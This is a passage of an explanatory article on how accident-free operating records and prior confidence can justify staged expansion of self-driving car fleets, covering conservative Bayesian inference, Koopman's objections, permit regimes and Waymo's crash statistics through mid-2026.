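| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The shorter the new period is relative to past operation, the less confidence an assessor needs beforehand that the system is fault-free. They still need some, because the reasoning, as Bishop and colleagues put it, "does not create evidence out of thin air". To be 90% sure that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has, the assessor needs to have been only 67% sure beforehand that it was fault-free. For an extension of 4%, prior confidence of less than 1% is enough. For a period 100 times as long as past operation, the record adds almost nothing, and the assessor needs nearly as much confidence before the trial as they want after it.

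For a fleet of constant size, the horizon converts directly into calendar time. Suppose the requirement is 95% and the assessor has 92% prior confidence, so that the horizon is five times past operation. If the first two months of a one-year pilot pass without a mishap, the guarantee covers the other ten months. In a mine with a fixed set of self-driving trucks and a planned life of 30 years, five years without a mishap would cover the remaining 25. If the fleet grows, the same horizon covers less calendar time.

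Small differences in the inputs can change the horizon a lot. Bishop and colleagues read from a graph that 90% prior confidence and a 95% requirement give a horizon of about five times past operation, but they note that the exact probability at that horizon is 94%. Meeting the full 95% would shorten the horizon to about three times past operation. The horizon is this sensitive whenever the requirement is only slightly above P. If the requirement is no higher than P, the horizon has no limit, because the prior belief alone meets it.

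Under the uniform prior, the car that has driven one million miles without killing anyone has about a 91% chance of driving another 100,000 miles without a death. CBI guarantees the same figure if the assessor was at least 12% sure beforehand that the car had no design fault that could kill. This requires far less than 90% confidence, but even 12% may be hard to justify for a car that relies on machine learning. If the assessor had no prior confidence that the pfd is zero or very small, CBI guarantees nothing, because the worst case is then a car that was certain to fail soon and got through the first million miles by luck.

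Some systems will face far fewer demands in operation than they can be given in testing. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that has passed 1,000 realistic tests and will face 100 demands in its lifetime. With 90% prior confidence, they put the probability of a lifetime without failure above 95%, and the formula gives 99.6%.

Salako and Muhammad use the program that passed 4,602 tests to measure how many more tests a cautious assessor needs. An assessor with a uniform prior could be 99% sure that the program would handle the next 46 demands. A second assessor states only the probability that the same prior gives to three ranges of the pfd: up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that. Under CBI, the second assessor needs 46,861 tests to reach the same 99%. Stating the probabilities of more and narrower ranges would eventually make the CBI result match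 the ordinary one, so the tenfold difference comes from details of the uniform prior that few assessors could defend. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that such pessimism can make a prediction useless, and advise anyone who has strong grounds for a full prior to use that prior.

### A test fleet of one, three and nine cars

Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that the pfd of a car meant for public roads is zero, because the car has too many functions and many of them depend on machine learning. They suppose instead that simulation, laboratory tests and driving on closed circuits have given a decision maker 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most 10^(−8) per kilometre. They describe this rate as near the average for human drivers. The comparison fits only deaths, since 10^(−8) per kilometre is about 1.6 per 100 million miles and crashes of all kinds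 are over a hundred times more common.

The decision maker requires a 90% probability of no accident during the test period. With 80% prior confidence, that guarantee extends to three times the distance already driven without an accident. (The exact guarantee at that distance is 89.8%, which Bishop and colleagues round to 90% in their table.) Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. One car drives in the first month, and if it has no accident, three cars can drive in the second. If they have no accident either, the fleet has completed four vehicle-months and can drive up to 12 more, so nine cars in the third month are within the limit.

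If the fleet then stops growing, it has 13 vehicle-months behind it and a horizon of 39. Nine cars use up 39 vehicle-months in about 4.3 months. Putting each stage through the formula, with the small bound treated as zero, gives these guarantees:

| Stage | Cars | Vehicle-months completed beforehand | Guaranteed probability of no accident in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
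| Month 2 | 3 | 1 | 89.8% |
| Month 3 | 9 | 4 | 91.0% |
| Next 4.3 months | 9 | 13 | 89.8% |

The 2022 paper contains a misprint at this point. It gives the second month a "probability of mishap at most 90%", but the figure should be 10%, because 90% is the required probability that no mishap occurs.

A car with 10^(−8) accidents per kilometre is not fault-free, but the difference hardly matters over a short trial. The fleet covers one million kilometres in the first 100 vehicle-months, and at this rate it would cause 0.01 accidents on average, which is small compared with the 10% risk that the decision maker has agreed to accept. For the final stage in the table, using this accident rate instead of zero lowers the guarantee from 89.8% to about 89.4%. Bishop and colleagues call this condition "effective fault-freeness", and it makes the method usable for a complex system that nobody believes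 to be perfect.

The approximation fails as operation grows. If all the assessor knows about a good car is that its accident rate is at most 10^(−8) per kilometre, the worst case is that the rate is exactly that. The car's chance of avoiding an accident then drops below 90% after 10.5 million kilometres, and no accident-free record, however long, can extend the horizon past that distance. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo's fleet drives that far in about 12 days. Bishop and colleagues consider such a limit neither useful nor credible for a system with a very long record. They expect developers to tighten the bound with more simulation and verification while the cars are driving, but leave open how much this would help.

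### The first month

The example does not justify the first vehicle-month. Before any operation, there is no record to lower the probability that the car is bad, and in the worst case a bad car crashes almost immediately. The guarantee is therefore only the prior 80%, below the required 90%. The rule of three times past operation can't help, because there is no past operation yet.

Whoever authorises that month of operation must accept a risk of up to 20% or add another belief. For example, it would be enough to show that even a car that misses the bound has at least a 50% chance of completing its first 10,000 kilometres without an accident, because half of the remaining 20% would bring the total to 90%. This claim is much easier to support than the original bound. Strigini and Povyakalo similarly suggest that modest evidence about the faulty case should accompany a claim of fault-freeness.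 The worked example doesn't include a belief about cars that miss the bound.

The same 20% also limits the risk of the whole plan. A car that meets the bound has about a 0.5% chance of an accident in all 52 vehicle-months, so the chance of any accident during the programme, judged before it starts, is at most about 20.4%. The risks of the four stages add up to far more than this, but they cannot all apply to the same car, because each stage has a different worst car. A limit of 20.4% still allows about a one in five chance of an accident, which could be fatal. An authority that required a 90% chance of no accident over the whole programme would have to refuse the plan.

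The worst car in the final stage would also be very dangerous, causing an accident every 260,000 kilometres on average, almost 400 times as often as the bound allows. It would have a 61% chance of completing the first three months without an accident, but only a 22% chance of doing so for the rest. The guarantee of nearly 90% already accounts for the possibility of such a car.

By that stage the fleet has driven 130,000 kilometres, or about 81,000 miles. A test based on driving alone would need roughly 3,400 times that distance to show, at 95% confidence, that the car's death rate is no higher than the human average. CBI has not made that claim any easier to support. A car slightly worse than 10^(−8) accidents per kilometre would have almost the same chance of a clean record as one that meets the bound, so the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is still 80%. The trial has supported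 several more months of testing, but it has not added any guaranteed confidence that the car is safe enough for general sale.

### What Bishop and colleagues claim for the method

Bishop and colleagues claim that confidence bootstrapping is substantially sound "in the right circumstances". They think it probably works for the whole life of vehicles that do well-understood jobs in protected places, such as a crane in a factory, a truck in an open-cast mine or a driverless metro train. These vehicles are few, their surroundings change little, and some could have safety systems simple enough for engineers to be highly confident that the systems have no faults. For cars sold to millions of people for use on any road, they make the claim only for early operation. With that many cars in use, even an acceptable model will eventually have accidents, and in this version of CBI a single accident invalidates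 the guarantee.

The guarantee also assumes that the pfd stays the same from the record to the planned period, so neither the vehicle nor its use may change in a way that makes mishaps more likely. This is hard to ensure with a small fleet because, as Bishop and colleagues point out, one test car cannot sample all the regions where later cars will drive. If the first car in the example spent its month in one city and the next three drove elsewhere, the horizon would be based on roads that those three do not use.

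Independence between demands may matter more than Bishop and colleagues suggest when they call it a tolerable approximation. Salako and Muhammad cite later CBI studies by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence significantly affected the results. CBI protects the assessor against a wrong choice of prior, but not automatically against a wrong model of how mishaps occur. Bishop and colleagues argue that even where people don't trust the method's exact numbers, it would still help them understand how expanding a fleet affects risk.

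Within these limits, a regulator can compare the calculation's result with a developer's more optimistic prediction, and a carmaker can estimate its risk of a recall before selling a model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the 2022 method as a way to contain risk early, while the conservative predictions gradually tighten as safe operation accumulates.

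Bishop and colleagues contrast their aim with aviation certification, which requires, at least in theory, that the risk be acceptably low for the whole lifetime of an aircraft type. They call their goal more modest, and argue that "its very modesty allows it to be argued and scrutinised rigorously". Reviewers can check every step from the prior belief and the record to the confidence horizon. The value of P still has to come from evidence outside the calculation, and Bishop and colleagues say that case studies are needed to show how to choose it for a machine-learning system.

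## The objection to relying on accident-free trials

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects to using each accident-free trial to justify a larger one. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, he criticises two versions of this argument. In the simpler version, a developer drives some distance without a mishap and concludes that more driving is safe enough. In the "probably perfect" version, the developer also relies on a prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault, as Bishop and colleagues do. Koopman argues that both expose people on public roads to undue risk. He sees the same problem in phased releases, where a developer installs a software update in a few cars and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong.

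Bishop and colleagues thank Koopman for comments on their drafts and describe their method as a mathematical form of the gradual approach he advocates. Both sides accept that road testing cannot prove a car safe before deployment, but they differ over what should justify the next step.

### What a clean record can miss

Even a dangerous car will probably complete a short trial without a death, so a phased release can mislead a developer into thinking an update is safe. Suppose an update makes fatal accidents 100 times as frequent as the human benchmark of 10^(−8) per kilometre, and 100 cars each drive 1,000 kilometres with it. The expected number of fatal accidents is 0.1, so there is a 90% chance that the developer sees none and sends the update to the whole fleet.

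Simulation only partly makes up for limited road testing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer who simulates 10 billion miles, using 100 million miles of recorded road data, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data. If there are 1,000 kinds of events this rare, about 370 will be missing from the data, and the cars will meet one of these about every 270,000 miles. To match human drivers, the cars would have to get through nearly all of these encounters without a death, despite not being prepared for them.

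CBI already accounts for the possibility that a car has only been lucky so far, so this argument alone doesn't refute it. An objection to CBI has to concern the prior confidence or the amount of risk that a regulator accepts.

### Extending operation on the strength of the safety case

Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of the mileage. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain how operation can test such an argument. The developer attaches measurements to the argument's claims, such as how often a camera fails to detect a pedestrian, and sets a threshold for each. Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on whether the other sensors make up for it,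 so the threshold has to come from the argument about the whole car. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

Such measurements can reveal a problem much sooner than accidents do. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every fatal accident. In the 100,000 kilometres of the phased release, an update that matched human drivers would produce about one near miss, while the one that is 100 times worse would produce about 100. The developer could then withdraw the worse update, probably before anyone died.

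The calculation depends on knowing how near misses relate to deaths in a new kind of car. Bishop and colleagues call the link between such indicators and accidents the major concern at this stage. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, also consider validating these indicators a significant challenge. A car could have few near misses on ordinary roads and still fail badly in a situation new to it.

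Koopman and Wagner therefore combine feedback from operation with as much testing and simulation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, and a strong safety culture, an approach they call a "positive trust balance." Before deployment, the developer must have evidence for expecting an acceptable level of safety. Feedback then reduces the remaining uncertainty. The developer may not set low initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. Even a small pilot needs a decision that the car is expected to be safe enough at that scale.

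This approach also exposes the public to a risk that nobody knows precisely. Koopman and Wagner accept that the average risk may look acceptable while the error bars include unacceptable outcomes. But a requirement on average risk can be stricter than a period claim. In the earlier example of a test fleet, the least favourable case after 13 vehicle-months includes a 13% chance that the car has an accident every 260,000 kilometres. The average accident rate is then about 50 times the human benchmark for fatal accidents, yet the guarantee of nearly 90% for the next stage still holds. A regulator who required an acceptable average would need more evidence before approving that stage. A safety case, however, need not give the regulator any figure for the chance that a pilot will hurt someone.

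### With and without a safety driver

A trained safety driver can make it reasonable to test a car that is not yet safe on its own. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and the driver as one system. The risk depends on how often the car fails dangerously, multiplied by how often the driver then fails to prevent the consequences.

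Improving the car can make the driver worse at catching its mistakes, because people find it hard to stay alert when nothing happens. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in 10,000 of them, so there is one accident every 10 million miles. If the car improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver becomes inattentive and misses one in 500, there is one accident every 5 million miles, which makes the trial twice as dangerous.

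In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly distracted by a phone. According to Koopman and Widen, the car's tracking software had defects, its designers had expected pedestrians to cross only at official crossings, and the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking was switched off. Federal investigators found that the driver was not paying attention, but also that Uber's poor safety culture had created the conditions for the crash. The driver received probation after a plea deal, and the company faced no criminal charge. Koopman and Widen argue that a company should not use its test drivers to shield itself from responsibility.

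Accident-free driving with a safety driver is also weaker evidence of how safe the car is without one. If safety drivers prevent 99 of every 100 accidents the car would otherwise cause, a million accident-free kilometres with them provide only as much evidence about the car alone as 10,000 without them. A confidence horizon of three times past operation would then be 30,000 kilometres instead of 3 million. The developer can recover some evidence by working out which interventions prevented an accident, but has to judge what would have happened without them.

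Koopman finds driverless "safety testing" hard to justify because it removes the safety driver, the protection that made testing an unproven car defensible. A developer who uses a safety driver can argue that the driver is alert and able to correct the car's mistakes. Without one, the safety of other road users depends on the car, whose own safety the test is supposed to establish. Starting with a few cars reduces total exposure but doesn't make any of them safer.

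Cruise, an American robotaxi company, had already reached driverless operation when one of its cars collided with a fire truck in August 2023, injuring someone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its active fleet, as Koopman (2024) recounts. Another crash in San Francisco that October led to the suspension of Cruise's activities. Cutting a fleet after a crash limits further harm, but it cannot protect the people already hurt.

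### Ten times the benchmark risk

In a trial of one million kilometres, a 90% period claim allows up to a 10% chance of a fatal accident. At the benchmark rate of 10^(−8) fatal accidents per kilometre, the expected number of fatal accidents over the trial is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is about 1%. The claim therefore permits about ten times the benchmark risk.

Differences of this size already exist between places where people drive every day. In *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) told a US Senate committee that, as a South Carolinian, he is ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in the United Kingdom. His comparison is per person, not per kilometre, but it gives a sense of scale.

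The multiple shrinks as trials get longer. For a single trial of a million kilometres, the extra risk is at most about nine percentage points, which a regulator might accept in return for the knowledge gained. But the overall risk grows with the number of trials. If ten developers each ran such a trial with an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one fatal accident would be 65%, compared with about 10% for human drivers covering the same total distance.

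A limit on the chance of a first accident doesn't limit the number of victims either. Koopman and Widen note that every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so a faulty update could cause several severe crashes before the developer withdrew it. They also cite a survey by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. A trial with ten times the benchmark risk is far from meeting either standard.

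### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have no choice about sharing the road with it, and the developer gets most of the immediate benefit of the trial. In written evidence to Congress (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023), Koopman warned that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users.

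*AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who believes that a drug trial with as many deaths as the road trials would have been halted. He concedes that the legal parallel is inexact. Volunteers in a drug trial give individual consent, which a developer could hardly obtain from everyone on a public street.

Society doesn't ask for individual consent to other traffic risks. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* admits that testing puts the public at risk, but points out that teenagers also learn on public roads, at first with an adult beside them. Koopman replies in a recent essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, that young drivers are a small share of traffic and become safer within a few years. But if one immature computer driver controlled most of the cars in a city, the roads could become more dangerous for a long time.

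The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit later. Koopman and Widen call it ethically controversial to expose present road users to more danger to make future ones safer, especially since the future benefit is uncertain. They ask whether developers should test prototypes in disadvantaged areas, where injured residents are likely to receive less compensation, and whether higher levels of government should be able to stop a city from banning tests near active schools.

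Public authorities can give a kind of collective consent to a trial, provided they can supervise it. The European Transport Safety Council warned in *Europe's robotaxi expansion risks lack of safety oversight* (March 2026) that the commercial rollout was outpacing the capacity to investigate crashes. Densham, writing on behalf of the charity Cycling UK, asked in *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* whether cyclists should accept Waymo's planned London trial at all.

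### What a stricter limit would cost

Bishop and colleagues leave the acceptable risk to the decision maker, so a regulator who finds a 10% risk too high can demand 99% confidence instead of 90%. An informal decision to extend a trial also accepts some risk, but nobody has to say how much. With the calculation, the public can at least see the figure and dispute it.

A stricter requirement greatly slows fleet expansion. With 80% prior confidence that the car is fault-free, a 90% requirement gives a horizon of almost three times past operation, while a 99% requirement gives about one eighth of past operation. To justify another million kilometres, the fleet would need about 7.9 million accident-free kilometres under the 99% requirement, compared with about 350,000 under the 90% requirement. If the prior belief is only that the car's accident rate is no higher than 10^(−8) per kilometre, hardly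 any record would be long enough to meet the 99% requirement, because a car at exactly that rate already has a 1% risk of an accident over the next million kilometres.

The regulator can therefore remove the tenfold excess, but only with much more evidence before or during the trial. Koopman's objection then concerns whether anyone can justify the prior confidence, and the harms that the chosen definition of a mishap leaves out.

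### Harms that an average conceals

Total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their passengers but triple the number of pedestrian deaths. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so the total would be about 22,600, well below the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year now. People who could not afford a robotaxi would face a much higher risk on foot. Koopman uses this scenario to argue that a lower total is not enough, but doesn't predict it will happen.

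A low average accident rate can also hide conditions in which accidents are more likely. Gizmodo describes a study in which vehicles with automated driving systems generally had fewer accidents than human drivers, but had 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk and almost twice as many when turning.

A period claim that covers every fatal accident still allows all of the permitted risk to fall on pedestrians. Pedestrians account for about 19% of American road deaths, so at the human benchmark the chance of killing a pedestrian in a million kilometres is about 0.2%. A 10% risk made up only of pedestrian deaths would be about 50 times that. A regulator could require a separate claim for pedestrians, with a 99.8% probability that none dies. By the CBI formula, extending operation to three times the existing record would then require about 99.6% prior confidence that the car has no fault that could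 kill a pedestrian.

Other harms never appear in crash statistics. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of the incidents that the city of Austin recorded between July 2023 and June 2026. A period claim could also count these as mishaps, but a fleet would probably have too many of them for a claim of zero mishaps to be useful.

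Koopman (2025) argues that safety engineers should satisfy several constraints at once instead of minimising a single measure of risk. The constraints in his later essay include an accident record no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles, no substantial shift of risk onto any identifiable group, competent defensive driving, and compliance with traffic law and industry safety standards. A good result on one constraint cannot make up for failing another. On this view, a regulator who accepted the CBI calculation in full would still have established only part of the case for letting the trial continue.

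## The case for learning from deployment itself

Only a large fleet drives far enough to show how often its cars kill people, so a regulator who holds a fleet back for lack of evidence also delays that evidence. Some researchers therefore argue for putting self-driving cars into general use early. They expect mass use to reveal how safe the cars are and to make them safer sooner, though the public bears the risk in the meantime.

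### Why only 100 cars?

In the December 2025 mailing-list thread that Chambers reproduces, the software researcher Derek Jones accepted Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles. He called the 400 years they derived from it "just silly", because they had assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. Jones proposed 100,000 cars instead, each driving for one hour on 250 days a year at 25 miles per hour. That fleet would cover 625 million miles a year and reach 8.8 billion in 14 years. It would take just over five months to cover the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock require.

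Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking how anyone could justify mass operation before it began. A fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass operation, so someone must have approved it before the evidence existed. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die during the 8.8 billion miles. If they were ten times as dangerous, about 960 would die unless someone stopped the fleet first.

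Jones is still right that a large fleet produces evidence quickly. His fleet would drive about 52 million miles in its first month. Cars as safe as human drivers would have a 2% chance of causing three or more deaths in that month, while cars ten times as dangerous would have a 92% chance. A large fleet also meets rare situations sooner. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would encounter an event that occurs once in 100 million miles about every four and a half years, and Jones's fleet would encounter it about six times a year.

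### The cost of waiting

In the same thread, Strigini mentions another RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, which recommends rapid adoption of self-driving cars despite the difficulty of proving them safe enough. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves used a model to compare 500 scenarios of how the cars might be introduced, adopted and improved. One policy allows general use once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the stricter policies require them to be 75% or 90% safer.

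Deploying autonomous vehicles early saves more lives than waiting in nearly all the short-term scenarios and in every long-term one, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference is thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In some scenarios, waiting leads to more than half a million additional deaths.

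The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are in use. If self-driving cars did all American driving, a 10% improvement would prevent about 3,700 deaths a year at the 2025 level, and a 90% improvement about 33,000. Reaching the better car one year sooner would therefore save roughly as many lives as nine years of driving the worse one. If developers could learn as fast from simulation and supervised testing, early adoption would bring only the smaller benefit of the 10% improvement.

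The model also assumes that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers when the policy admits them, which is hard to check. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% improvement in the death rate would take 11 billion miles. Their formula gives about 51 billion miles for a 10% improvement, which Jones's fleet would need more than 80 years to drive. A regulator who intended to follow the early policy could admit a car that was 10% more dangerous than human drivers and not find out for decades.

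Cheap, convenient robotaxis could also reduce the benefit by leading people to travel more by car. An 11% increase in miles would cancel a 10% reduction in the death rate. An early disaster could also halt the learning. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that two notorious crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Cruise robotaxi, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

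In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) lists among the industry's overstated claims the idea that a future reduction in risk justifies taking chances now. He recommends a policy of doing no harm, under which a city should see no deaths for several years, which is a claim about a limited period of operation. A fleet operating at Waymo's mid-2026 pace would need a death rate about one sixtieth of the human rate to have a 90% chance of going three years without a death.

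Kalra and Groves add up deaths over decades, so they count a life lost this year the same as a life saved in 2045. Koopman gives priority to the people on the road now. Mileage data cannot settle which view is right, but the case for early adoption is much stronger for a car that is clearly safer than human drivers than for one that is supposed to be 10% safer, because it takes far fewer miles to detect a large difference.

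### Permits in stages

California approves self-driving vehicles in steps. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

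Meeting the mileage minimum alone is weak evidence of safety. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one crash per 17,000 miles. American vehicles are involved in 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one per 300,000 miles, so the bound is 18 times the human rate. An average human driver would have about an 85% chance of covering the same distance without a reported crash. The car would need to drive about 900,000 miles without a crash to bring the bound down to the human rate.

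The 50,000-mile minimum provides almost no evidence about the death rate. If a car drives that far without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is still about 5,500 times the human average. A car 100 times as deadly as human drivers would have a 95% chance of driving that far without a death, and even a car 1,000 times as deadly would have a better than even chance. Miles driven with a safety driver provide even less evidence.

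Those miles can support a period claim if the safety case provides the prior confidence. If there is 80% prior confidence that the car has no fault that could kill, then after 50,000 miles without a death, the probability of no death over roughly the next 150,000 miles is at least 90%. Waymo's cars average about 50,000 miles a year each, so 150,000 miles covers three robotaxis for a year. California's DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, and the weather it operates in, when public safety requires it. A regulator with these powers could keep a fleet within the distance and conditions that the evidence covers.

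The test miles also have to resemble the later driving. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes draft rules for heavy trucks under which the 500,000 driverless miles had to cover the whole range of intended operating conditions. Up to 400,000 of them could come from outside California, which widens the range of roads in the record but leaves as few as 100,000 miles on the roads the state is responsible for.

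Britain separates pilots from full authorisation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can permit passenger services that use vehicles still on trial. For full authorisation, a vehicle must satisfy a legal self-driving test, based on principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to allow commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

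"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than average driving, and harder to check against an operating record. Waymo's safety data page explains that crash reports often identify drunk drivers, but nobody has good figures for how many miles drunk and sober drivers each cover. Without those figures, an assessor can't calculate a crash rate for careful drivers to compare with a fleet's.

### Waymo's record up to June 2026

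Waymo has the largest published record of driverless operation. The record covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

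To make this comparison, Waymo uses police crash reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

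The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on those counts and cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
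| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. If Waymo's cars had serious crashes as often as human drivers do, 58 would be expected, and the probability of three or fewer would be far below one in a billion. The reduction in injury crashes has also stayed roughly constant as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles.

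The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The smallest reduction for which Waymo gives a percentage was in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied an earlier part of the record. They found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

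### How well the comparison holds up

The main danger in such a comparison is setting the human benchmark too high. One way to test this is to remove the correction for unreported injuries, which lowers the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower than that.

The IIHS researchers made their own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo logged from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 crashes on public roads, 22% met that standard, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving without a human driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate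 for police-reportable crashes and 81% below it for injury crashes. The 95% interval for the 68% figure is about 59% to 75%, counting only the chance variation in 64 crashes.

The results vary by city. The IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results cover different crashes and years, but the benchmark probably matters too. Waymo gives more weight to dense areas with many crashes, while the IIHS uses the whole urban area without that adjustment. The estimated advantage in a single city therefore depends on choices of method on which reasonable researchers differ.

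Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They attribute most of the result to automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, partly answers this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. Modern safety equipment therefore accounts for little of the difference in claims.

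Some of Waymo's cars drive empty between passengers, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. In an earlier edition of its data page, Waymo accepted that this explains part of the reduction in injuries. But it pointed out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about the same proportion as injuries.

Waymo also can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and none of the five cities has much snow. The record combines many software versions, so it reflects average performance over several years rather than the performance of the cars on the road today. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, says that dashboards of overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

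The evidence establishes that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. It has also had far fewer serious-injury crashes, although the exact reduction is less certain. A neurosurgeon quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares driverless cars to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Waymo's injury figures are strong enough to support that comparison, but only for the system that was tested, and the benefit in deaths is still uncertain.

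### Deaths

Waymo still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its category of serious injury or worse includes fatal crashes, but a reduction in that category could come almost entirely from fewer nonfatal injuries.

At the national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If the fleet had no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its death rate almost exactly equal to the human average. But the record includes at least one death. The Arizona news article *Data* recounts that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The official death rate counts such a death, but a claim limited to accidents caused by the self-driving functions might leave it out.

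Each death raises the distance required. With x deaths during the test, the assessor looks for a distance n so long that a car with death rate p would have only a 5% chance of x or fewer deaths:

e^(−pn) × [1 + pn + … + (pn)^x / x!] = 0.05.

For no deaths, this gives pn ≈ 3. For one death, the equation is e^(−pn)(1 + pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 4.74. The table is based on Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the assumption that Waymo keeps driving 50 million miles a quarter without further deaths.

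| Deaths so far | Expected deaths needed (pn) | Miles needed | When Waymo would reach this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | July 2026 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | Around the end of 2027 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | Late summer 2028 |

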